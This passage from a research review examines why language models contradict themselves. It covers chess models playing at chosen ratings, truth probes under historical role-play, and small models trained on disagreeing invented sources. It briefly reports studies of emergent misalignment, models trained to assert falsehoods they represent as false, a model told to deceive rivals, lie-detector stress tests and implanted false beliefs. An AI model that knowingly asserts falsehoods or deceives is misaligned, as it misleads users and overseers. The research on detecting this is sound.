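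While the model played, Karvonen added a multiple of this vector to its activations at several layers:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations, v is the skill vector and α sets the size of the change. A positive α should make the model play more like a strong player, and a negative α more like a weak one. If α is too large, the model writes random characters, so Karvonen checked that more than 98% of its moves were still legal.

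The opponent was Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, explains that Stockfish at low levels still looks deeply into a position but often deliberately picks an inferior move. Some games began normally, and others began with 20 random moves. The table gives the model's score as a percentage over 5,000 games in each condition.

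| Model and opening | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the vector made the larger model score 11.9% in normal games, although its weights had not changed. This fits with the model having started to imitate weak players, but tampering with a network can also easily make it play worse, even if its moves remain legal. Karvonen does not report a comparison with a random vector of the same size. Improvements are better evidence of imitation, because random changes to a network rarely make it play better.

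In normal games, adding the vector improved the larger model's score by only 2.7 points. Some of that gain may be luck, since Karvonen reports the best of several versions of the vector. He suggests the model had little room to improve because the average rating in its training games was 1,690, above the model's own level.

### Weak players or unfamiliar boards

The vector helped much more after random openings, where it raised the larger model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. By the Elo formula, the random openings had lowered the model's playing strength by about 420 rating points, and the vector restored about 230 of them.

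Karvonen's explanation is that players who begin with 20 random moves are probably bad at chess, so a good predictor should predict that they will keep playing badly. The skill probe gives this some support, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly opened games as played by weak players. However, the probe was trained on ordinary games and could only classify players as weak or strong, so it had no category for games that were simply strange.

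The larger model was much better than the smaller one in normal games, but after random openings they scored almost the same, 16.7% and 15.7%. This is a further hint that both were imitating the same sort of weak player. When Karvonen added the vector, the larger model again did clearly better.

The alternative explanation is that the boards were unfamiliar and the model didn't know what to do. Lopsided starting positions can't fully explain the low score, because they should pull it towards 50%, and it fell far below that.

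A chess model can play worse on unfamiliar boards even if it has never had weak players to imitate. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a model trained on Stockfish's evaluations that had a blitz rating of 2054 in normal chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point gap is only a rough guide, but it is larger than the whole loss in Karvonen's experiment.

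The size of the effect depends on the test. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, also trained a model on moves chosen by Stockfish. It chose Stockfish's top move in 56.3% of ordinary test positions but only 22.7% of shuffled starting positions. Much of this drop may have occurred because shuffled starting positions have several moves that are about equally good. Puzzles with only one good move avoid that problem. On these, the model's accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% when the board had combinations of pieces that the researchers had removed from its training data, such as three white queens. On the strangest boards, which had up to 15 knights, it chose Stockfish's top move just 2% of the time.

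Both explanations are probably partly right. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, a vector taken from ordinary games would be unlikely to restore so much of the lost strength. But the vector could also help for reasons that have little to do with imitation. Strong players' games contain tidier positions as well as better moves, so adding the vector might make the later layers process a strange position more like a normal one. In a blog post about the work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says the missing half of the model's performance could be due to either difficulty with unusual games or the crudeness of the vector.

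Two changes to the opening would help separate the effect of weak play from that of an unfamiliar position. First, both players could bring out a knight and then put it back, which would return the board to the starting position but make it look as if neither player was trying very hard. Second, Stockfish could play both sides at full strength for ten turns after the random opening, which would leave the board unusual but make the recent moves strong. If Karvonen's explanation is right, the model should play worse after the wasted knight moves and better after Stockfish's moves.

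### One position at eleven ratings

Karvonen's experiment compares whole games, which soon reach different positions. Jiao and colleagues instead kept the position the same and changed only the rating of the player the model was imitating.

Jiao and colleagues used Maia-2, a network that Tang and colleagues had trained on 169 million rapid games to predict people's moves, including their mistakes. Its input is the current position and both players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The input doesn't include earlier moves, so the network can't use them to estimate the players' strength. Jiao and colleagues gave both players the same rating in every test. The network runs the same number of steps at every rating, so extra computation can't explain better play at higher ratings.

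Tang and colleagues found that varying the player's rating changed Maia-2's top move in at most 22% of positions. The probabilities it gives to moves can shift even when the top move stays the same. In one puzzle with a checkmate available in one move, the probability of the right move rose from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900.

Jiao and colleagues looked only at the top move, which can differ a lot from what a typical player does. Suppose players at some rating play the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that predicts this correctly and always plays its top move would choose the best move every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a model trained on game transcripts could sometimes outplay everyone in its training data, which they trace to favouring the most likely moves when sampling. If half of the players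 made the same mistake instead, a model that always plays its top move would make it every time. So when a blunder is Maia-2's top move at a low rating, it should usually be one that many weak players make. But some may just be bad predictions, since Maia-2 predicts bad moves less accurately than good ones.

The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest strength setting, switches to the best move at some higher setting, and plays that move at every setting above it. The network's top move is the same on every run, so there is no disagreement between repeated runs to subtract.

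In these positions, the same weights find the best move at the highest rating, so the blunder at the lowest rating doesn't mean the network is incapable of finding it. The moves alone don't show whether a low rating stops the network from working out the relevant facts about the board or changes how it uses them.

### What the network represents at each rating

To decide between these possibilities, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes to detect 172 facts about a position. Of these, 128 concern threats to a piece on a particular square, such as whether White attacks e5 more times than Black defends it. The rest include forks, pins, exposed kings and control of open files. In 93.6% of the positions, the network's move failed to deal with at least one of these facts at low ratings but dealt with it at higher ones.

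The probes were about 96% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy barely depended on the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the 11 settings for a typical fact. The network evidently still represented that a piece was under attack when it chose a move that left the piece open to capture.

Each setting had its own probes, so the facts might have been present at every rating but stored differently. The researchers therefore tested every probe at the other ten settings without retraining it. Average accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. In the worst case, probes from the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest one.

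Some of this stability is unsurprising given Maia-2's structure. The network first processes the board without using the ratings. The ratings affect only two later blocks, and each block adds its results to the existing numbers instead of replacing them, so much of the earlier information can pass through unchanged.

The 172 facts are also elementary, since they can all be read off the current board without planning ahead. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, the probes did better at high ratings than at low ones, but they detected whether a player has two bishops equally well at every rating. So a low rating may well weaken the network's representation of who is winning, even if it doesn't affect how the network represents the basic facts. But probes for the evaluation did better when placed before the ratings entered the network than after,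 so the network had computed more about the evaluation than it retained.

### Better moves at low ratings

Jiao and colleagues tested whether the network could act on what the probes had detected. They tried two ways of getting better moves from it at low ratings, using the 71 facts for which they had enough positions.

They began by retraining the last layer, which turns the network's final 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. This layer contains 8.2% of the network's parameters and doesn't receive the ratings directly. They kept everything before it fixed, so what the probes had measured didn't change. For each fact, they trained a separate last layer on positions where the best move deals with that fact, then tested it on positions left out of training.

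The other method amplified parts of the network's internal state without changing its weights. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, which here contained 16,384. The researchers picked the features that best indicated each fact, multiplied them by between 2 and 20, and fed the altered activations back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table shows how often Maia-2's top move was the best move.

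| Rating | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the last layer removed most of the difference between ratings. Amplifying the relevant features removed less of it, but far more than amplifying random features did, so the improvement depended on which features were amplified.

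### How much the recovery proves

Jiao and colleagues chose positions that the unchanged network always gets wrong at its lowest setting and right at its highest, which exaggerates the starting gap. The lowest row of the table combines the lowest setting with the next one up, so all of the 14.4% comes from the second setting, where the network must be right about 29% of the time. The table leaves out the highest setting.

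Testing on new positions doesn't fix this, since those were selected in the same way. The experiment shows that a model can play below its ability, but not how often it does. Tang and colleagues found that about 22% of positions had this kind of switch to the best move, and about half of Jiao and colleagues' candidates involved a blunder at the lowest setting. Based on these figures, perhaps a tenth of positions would qualify. The experiment also leaves out positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, where a lack of ability is most likely to matter.

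Another concern is that the last layer may have learned something new from the right answers supplied in retraining, instead of revealing information the network already had. Jiao and colleagues repeated the retraining using only the network's states at its highest rating, where it already found the best moves. In the lowest rating band, this new layer was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% after the original retraining. So the layer didn't need to learn the answers from low-rated states, which must have been similar enough to the high-rated ones for the same layer to work on both.

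They also checked whether each new layer had simply become better at chess. On positions involving other facts, the layers did worse on average than the unchanged network in every band but the lowest. The researchers conclude that each layer had learned to use one particular kind of knowledge.

A less impressive explanation could also account for that result. Suppose the fact is that an enemy piece on e5 is poorly defended. The best move in every training position then deals with that piece, typically by capturing it. A layer that learned little more than to favour captures on e5 would do very well on new positions of the same kind and badly on most others. Training only on high-rated states doesn't rule this out, because the layer would learn the same habit from them. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the researchers in effect showing the network which feature of the position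 mattered.

The same objection applies to amplifying features. It is a bit like telling a student that there is a fork on the board, which makes the puzzle easier, though only if the student knows what to do about forks. The amplification strength was also chosen to produce as many best moves as possible on the training positions. A fairer test would retrain a single last layer on high-rated states from all kinds of positions at once, so that nothing indicated which fact mattered.

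Still, the amplification is the best evidence that the network can use the information the probes detect. It changed moves, while amplifying random features mostly didn't, and probe accuracy afterwards differed by less than one point on average. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that this is the only way Maia-2 adapts to a rating, or that the adaptation takes place in the last layer. In the original network, the last layer is the same for every rating, so a low rating must change the moves by changing the numbers that reach that layer.

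### A stated rating and an inferred one

Maia-2 is told what strength of player to imitate, which gives it a big advantage over a language model that contradicts itself. Its two moves for the same position don't contradict each other as predictions, because a beginner may well blunder where an expert wouldn't. Maia-2 is closer to a model told to play Aristotle than to one that answers both yes and no when nobody has mentioned a speaker.

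The rating given to Maia-2 fixes most of the speaker weight p(s|c) in the mixture formula in advance. Karvonen's model has to infer this weight from the moves, and its estimate may be wrong or uncertain. If it is uncertain, the model may combine the moves of strong and weak players, which never happens as clearly in Maia-2. Still, each rating band includes many players who disagree with one another, and one player may choose differently on different days.

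*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) falls between these two cases. It sets the player's strength with a prompt in ordinary English. The researchers left a strong chess network unchanged and trained an additional branch to read the prompt and adjust the network's computation. The model's play varied continuously with the rating in the prompt. Many of the training prompts left out the rating or other details, so the model had to predict the game from the remaining details. This is more like prompting an assistant, but the model still learned from billions of games with accurate descriptions of the players.

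*Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a newer model that can also use earlier positions in the game. These improved its predictions most for low-rated players, probably because they gave information about the person playing. Making the model larger helped little at low ratings, which the paper attributes to weak players being inherently unpredictable. If so, a model that imitates a weak player well should give varying answers even when the speaker stays the same. In the disagreement identity, that variation counts as disagreement within speakers, although it comes from faithful imitation rather than the model's lack of ability.

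It is therefore still unknown whether inferring a speaker also leaves a model's knowledge intact. Karvonen's model would be a good one to test. Researchers could search millions of games for pairs that reached the same position, one between weak players and one between strong players. Both transcripts would be ordinary games, so neither the difficulty of the position nor its strangeness could explain a difference in the model's next move. Most such pairs would occur early in the game, when there is little evidence of the players' skill, so the effect might be small. If the model did blunder more often after the weak players' moves, the same probes could show whether it still represented the threats it had failed to counter.

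## Historical figures: what the model says and what it represents as true

When the chess network Maia-2 played at a beginner's rating, it still represented the threats it failed to counter. Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models playing historical figures. A model playing Charles Darwin may agree that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that physicists of his time believed in. It may call the same claim false when it isn't playing anyone. The researchers tested whether the model still represents such a claim as false while speaking as Darwin.

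### Two sets of falsehoods

A persona prompt can change a truth probe's scores for reasons unrelated to the persona's beliefs. In this experiment, most personas lowered the scores of both true and false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared falsehoods that the figure would probably have accepted (*era-believed* statements, such as the one about the aether) with falsehoods on similar topics that the figure would have rejected (*era-false* statements). For Darwin, the era-false statements include misconceptions that scientists had debunked by 1882.

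A change that affects all falsehoods should shift the scores of both sets equally. If the era-believed statements end up scoring higher than the era-false ones, the persona's views have probably affected the scores.

The researchers used 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were general types such as an Athenian chronicler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each category for each persona, half about the persona's own field and half about general knowledge of the period. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated the key tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

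### Ways of inducing a persona

Sturgeon and colleagues induced each persona in four ways. A *system prompt* described the character's identity, period, manner and limits of knowledge. With *in-context facts*, the prompt contained up to 32 questions about the figure's life with first-person answers, but didn't name the figure. In *persona fine-tuning*, they trained the model on 300 answers that another model had written in character. *Character training* began with a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview. They trained the model to prefer replies that followed the constitution over its own out-of-character replies, then fine-tuned it on self-descriptions written in character.

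They also checked whether Llama had adopted the persona by asking for its name, birthplace and similar details. Llama answered in character 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98.4% after persona fine-tuning, but only 50.4% with 32 in-context facts. The facts worked well for famous people but often failed completely for obscure ones, so a small change in truth scores with this method may just mean that Llama failed to identify the figure.

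The comparison case was *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. After the researchers trained Llama on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0%.

### How far the truth scores moved

Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe scores so that 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. They also tested how firmly each model held to a false claim. They inserted the claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then asked the model if it was sure and told it that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

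| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning Llama to play a historical figure made it speak like that figure but barely changed how it represented the figure's mistaken beliefs. When challenged, it defended 14.2% of the false claims that were believed in the figure's era, compared with 64.9% of the true claims that the figure would have accepted. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so the low rate isn't only due to it dropping the persona.

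However, the era-believed statements averaged 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average for false statements. Llama may have been unsure about some of them before fine-tuning, and for those the experiment can't rule out a lack of knowledge.

The scores in the table are not fully comparable. The 0.124 for character training comes from layer 30 and is the rise for era-believed statements minus any rise for era-false ones. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56. At that layer, character training scored 0.201 and persona fine-tuning scored close to zero on the same measure. The layer 56 figures are probably more reliable, because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at layer 30 when the statements appeared in chat format.

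The 0.28 for emergent misalignment also covers only the two categories where scores rose most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average rise across all 13 categories tested was about 0.11. The 56% defence rate covers all 13, including harmless errors about capital cities and mountains. The misaligned model often defended these errors too, so the training may have made it generally harder to talk out of a claim.

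The character training result depends heavily on the probe. The 0.201 comes from a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth. The original model's probe gives only 0.04, but it gives 0.39 if its scale is reset using the fine-tuned model's scores for known true and false statements. The emergent misalignment result doesn't have this problem, because the original probe shows a larger rise than the retrained one.

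The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment either. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to play Ada Lovelace, using as many examples as they used for emergent misalignment, and it defended 3.3% of her false beliefs. The misaligned model defended 45.8% of its falsehoods.

### A small effect of the speaker

Persona fine-tuning hardly raised the scores of believed falsehoods, but the figure's opinions had some effect. Under all four methods, Llama's scores for era-believed statements fell less than its scores for era-false ones. At layer 56, the difference was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for in-context facts. The difference was positive for all 15 personas under persona fine-tuning and the system prompt, and for 14 under character training.

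These are raw probe scores, not positions on the 0–1 scale. The difference of 0.56 for character training appears to correspond to the original probe's 0.04 on that scale. At the same rate, the largest difference, 0.93, would be about 0.07. On Qwen, the differences on the 0–1 scale ranged from 0.03 to 0.09.

Some of the effect on Llama came from having any facts in the prompt. In a test at layer 30, facts about the right person produced a difference of 0.88, facts taken from the other 14 personas produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced about 0.35, so most of the effect didn't require the right biography. The evidence is clearer on Qwen, where facts about the right person produced a difference of 1.18 and none of the controls produced a positive difference.

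### Imitation rather than ignorance

Llama readily adopted the figures' identities and worldviews, but its truth scores for their mistaken beliefs stayed nearly the same, and it usually retracted those beliefs when challenged. A model that didn't know whether the aether existed should be just as uncertain with or without the Darwin persona. The findings therefore fit imitation of a speaker much better than ignorance, at least after persona fine-tuning. They are also consistent with the exam results, where personas often kept using the model's own knowledge.

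The experiment shows that a model can contradict itself by imitating speakers, without losing knowledge. But the model was told or trained to play the part, so the experiment doesn't show that contradictions arise this way when nobody has assigned a speaker.

Character training is harder to classify. It made Llama defend falsehoods that people believed in the figure's era 62.3% of the time, but only 13.5% of the time for claims also considered false then. It also raised the rate at which the model denied modern truths by 37.5 percentage points over the untrained model. The truth scores changed too, so the model may no longer just be saying things it represents as false. Still, its mistakes closely follow the figure's opinions, which a general loss of knowledge wouldn't explain.

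Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. Results in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) complicate the second claim. The researchers trained models to assert false versions of 12 recent news events. All the models learned to state the falsehoods, but the more strongly a model still represented the truth, the more misaligned its answers to unrelated questions were (correlation 0.96). Training on a coherent story in which the falsehood was true made models believe it more deeply and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

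Both results can be right, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in the facts they had trained on, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested falsehoods far removed from medicine. But a misaligned model evidently does not always come to believe what it says. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggested, and found limited evidence that it has a stable internal signature. Emergent misalignment is therefore an uncertain standard for judging whether a model's beliefs have really changed.

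### What the probes may be measuring

The probes may still be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The training statements can't rule this out, because true statements are usually also more likely to appear in text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment where a model is given a secret and is supposed to deceive rivals who ask for it. If a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, we can't tell whether it tracks the truth or the model's answer, because the two always match in those conversations.

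Role-play helps distinguish truth from what the speaker is likely to say. If the probe mainly tracked likelihood in context, prompting the model to play Darwin should have greatly raised the score for the claim that the aether exists. Scores for such claims barely rose, so the concern that the probe tracks likelihood only slightly weakens the main result.

This problem is more serious for the small effect of the speaker, because a probe that mostly tracks truth but also responds a little to likelihood would produce this effect even if the model's representation of truth hadn't moved. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context had a sizeable effect on probes of this kind, which may be why neutral encyclopedia facts also affected Llama.

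As a check, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it reached 95.2% accuracy. Its direction in the network was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The truth probe therefore does not just detect what the figure would endorse, though it could still respond to coherence or likelihood in some other way.

The results may also depend on the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods from models playing 15 personas that contradict established facts. Many of the probes failed to flag these falsehoods reliably, but a new probe still separated true from false. So when a probe's scores change under role-play, the model may still represent the truth in a way the probe misses.

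A stable truth score also doesn't show that the model uses this representation when it answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that general truth directions were good for detecting falsehoods but worse than domain-specific directions for changing a model's behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues found a real but weak relationship between truth scores and how often persona-trained models defended statements. The models defended statements one standard deviation below the average score about 7% of the time, and those one above 27% of the time. The researchers didn't alter the models' internal states to test whether the representation caused this difference.

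### Conversations that reverse the scores

Truth scores can change far more than they did in the historical role-play. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They inserted both possible answers to yes/no questions and read the model's activations at each answer. They then subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, so a negative result means the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

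The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. The probe's scores reversed, perhaps because it had learned which answer suited the situation instead of which was true. They therefore trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that a probe had to identify the true answer in both.

Even these stricter probes reversed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers replayed this conversation as though Gemma had written it. The probe then scored the wrong answers about chakras above the right ones, and Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. On general facts, the probe's scores held roughly steady and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, so the conversation hadn't simply damaged the model's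 ability to answer questions.

In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a deeper change in knowledge or belief. A lack of ability wouldn't explain why the scores changed with the speaker. But nobody knows for certain whether a model is conscious, so the chakra conversation is better evidence that representations of a known fact can reverse.

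### Why the findings differ

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also got large changes, using Llama 3.3 70B. That was the main model in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of model alone can't explain the difference. Slocum's team had another model write 20 system prompts arguing for a false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, and used the most effective one. Standard truth probes then usually scored the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods.

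But these claims weren't fully implanted in the model. It often abandoned them when another model argued against them or when it was prompted to answer according to what it really believed. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, and these probes still detected the falsehoods that came from prompts.

Simply stating a falsehood may have less effect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in prompts for Qwen3-8B. They translated the model's activations into words, rather than using a truth probe, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced these terms more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of invented facts,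 it treated new false facts in the prompt much like true ones. The original model rarely answered as if the false facts were true, so the researchers measured its activations on text that the fine-tuned model had written, which makes the comparison imperfect.

| Study | Model | What the model was given | Effect on truth readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | A historical figure to play, by prompt or persona fine-tuning | Small change |
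| Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | A persuasive case for a false fact | Usually reversed |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | A conversation in which the assistant takes a position | Reversed on that topic, roughly stable on general facts |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | A science fiction story the assistant has told | Much smaller change |
| Sutradhar and Roger | Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | A false fact stated in the prompt | Fact still flagged as false |

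The results most likely differ because the models had been given different kinds of text to read. The Darwin prompt described his period and the limits of his knowledge but didn't argue for the aether. Slocum and colleagues argued for the claim they tested, and in the chakra conversation the assistant had already committed itself to similar claims. Content on its own seems to matter less, since a story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed Gemma's scores. *Not One Belief* (2026) also suggests that commitment matters. It fitted a truth probe on the first turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and left the probe unchanged for later turns. The probe's scores moved with the answer the model kept after the user's next message.

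The studies also read the activations in different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own yes-or-no answer, where truth may be hard to separate from what suits the role. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's message. This difference probably isn't the main reason the studies disagree, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

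Because of these reversals, a truth probe won't always reveal a conflict between what a model says in a role and what it represents as true. But the right answer may still be recoverable. Lampinen and colleagues added one more exchange to the chakra conversation. The user said that the conversation had been an evaluation, and the assistant criticized its earlier replies. The scores on chakra questions then moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not fully recover.

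## Models trained from scratch on sources that disagree

When a model trained on web text contradicts itself, researchers can only guess whose writing it is imitating. To avoid guessing, they can invent a few sources, decide what each one gets wrong, and train small models only on text they write for those sources. They then know whether a model had the chance to learn the right answer and which sources gave it a different one.

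### Truthful authors as a recognizable group

Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones inside a language model. A model that learned only which claims are most common would have no need to represent this difference, and would repeat a popular myth as readily as a popular truth. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probes work because truthful authors resemble one another. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts. A model that recognizes this type of author can predict what such an author would write about a topic, even if it has never read that author on it.

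Under the hypothesis, models infer from the context whether the writer belongs to the truthful group and continue the text accordingly. This requires that the truthful authors in their training data share recognizable features. Joshi and colleagues apply the hypothesis only to falsehoods that appear in the training data, not to ones a model makes up, so many errors could still come from lack of ability.

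### An arithmetic with two readings

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a recognizable group matters by training four-layer networks on equations written by invented agents. Each line of training text gave the agent's name, two numbers joined by an operator, and the agent's answer. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true so that nothing about the arithmetic itself favoured the truth.

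The researchers use addition and subtraction only as an illustration. In one experiment, both readings added the two numbers and a constant, but the constant differed between the readings. In another, the readings combined digits. For example, one operator's true reading was the last digit of x plus the last digit of 2y, and its false reading was the first digit of 2x plus the last digit of y. The researchers chose readings of similar complexity so that the model would learn both at about the same time.

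A truthful agent used the true reading of an operator with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful one with a probability between 0 and 0.2. If two agents are truthful and two untruthful, two answers to the same question differ about 50% of the time when they come from randomly chosen agents, and about 17% of the time when they come from the same agent. By the disagreement identity, the remaining 33 points come from differences between agents.

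### With and without a truthful group

Joshi and colleagues made two versions of the training data, each with four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In one version, agents A and B were truthful about every operator, and agents C and D were truthful about none. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was truthful in general.

They then trained a linear probe to predict, from the network's state at the equals sign, whether its answer would be truthful. They fitted the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing which agent was right about which operator. The probe did better when the data contained a truthful group, regardless of the number of operators. Without a truthful group, its results varied more from run to run. But if no two agents were truthful about the same operator in that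 data, true answers were also rarer, which may itself have made probing harder.

The researchers also tested whether a network would extend an agent's reliability to an operator it had not seen that agent use. Agents A, B and C used all four operators in the training data, while D, E, F and G used only three. G was truthful about all three and D about none, with E and F in between. They then had the network complete equations in which D, E, F and G used the fourth operator.

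When A and B were truthful about everything and C about nothing, the network gave G the true reading of the fourth operator and D the false one. When A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, it gave G the false reading, although G had been the most truthful agent. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the training agent most similar to G, which shared two of G's true readings but was wrong about the fourth operator.

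Both networks were trained many times on the true reading of the fourth operator, so missing information doesn't explain the false answer for G. The network answered falsely because it had grouped G with the wrong speaker, which clearly fits the mixture-of-speakers explanation. The result also shows that a model may have learned the right answer and been given good evidence that the speaker is reliable, yet still answer wrongly because its training data didn't link reliability on one topic to reliability on another.

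### Two answers in one network

When the network gives an untruthful agent's answer, it might compute only that answer, or it might compute both the true and false answers and output one of them. Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read the true answer from the last layer and another to read the false one. They tested the probes on problems that paired the fourth operator with agents D to G, pairings that were not in the network's training data. As a control, they trained other probes to read the answer that a different operator would give.

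| Agent | True answer | Its control | False answer | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (untruthful) | 92.7% | 47.8% | 96.4% | 24.6% |
| E | 91.9% | 45.4% | 94.7% | 25.0% |
| F | 97.8% | 45.3% | 90.8% | 25.0% |
| G (truthful) | 100% | 46.3% | 79.3% | 23.9% |

The network encoded both answers for every agent. Joshi and colleagues conclude that it computes both and picks one according to the persona it has inferred. If so, post-training could make a model more truthful just by changing which answer it picks.

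The probes may have read the network's second most likely answer rather than a rejected answer stored separately. Even a truthful agent sometimes gives the false answer in this data, so a network that predicts the agent well must give both answers some probability, and it prepares those probabilities in its last layer. Data from agents that never made an exception would be a better test. Either way, the network could compute the true answer when it gave the false one, so like the chess network Maia-2 at low ratings, it had the relevant information and didn't act on it.

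### Truthfulness that carries over to new topics

Joshi and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in Alpaca, which had learned from ordinary text, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Their probe predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. It worked best when given the whole question, with an F1 score of about 65%, and did no better than guessing when given only the instructions. Adding the finished answer improved it only slightly.

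They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. They also tried fine-tuning on false answers and on two control sets of the same size, from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, which contain ordinary questions without a common wrong answer. The last column of the table covers 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions. The figures are percentages of truthful answers, and the researchers themselves were the human judges.

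| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automated judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. Alpaca probably had the information for many of the right answers already, and fine-tuning made it more likely to give them. The trivia control supports this, since general practice at answering questions didn't make the model more truthful. Fine-tuning on 20% of the data worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%, as we would expect if the training selected a type of speaker instead of teaching facts.

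But Alpaca may have learned something simpler, such as answering "no". Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. The other misconceptions were meant to check for such shortcuts, and the gain on them was only 5.2 points, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each score. The drop after training on false answers was much clearer, at 23.5 points. The scores also measure truth but not informativeness, so more cautious answers could explain some of the gain on TruthfulQA. There is therefore stronger evidence that Alpaca can move towards an untruthful speaker on new topics than towards a truthful one.

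### Inferring reliability without a name

Web text seldom identifies its author. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed names and differences of style from their training data. Each example made two unrelated claims, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. Either both claims were correct, or both had random answers in place of the correct ones. The only clue to whether the second claim was correct was whether the first one was.

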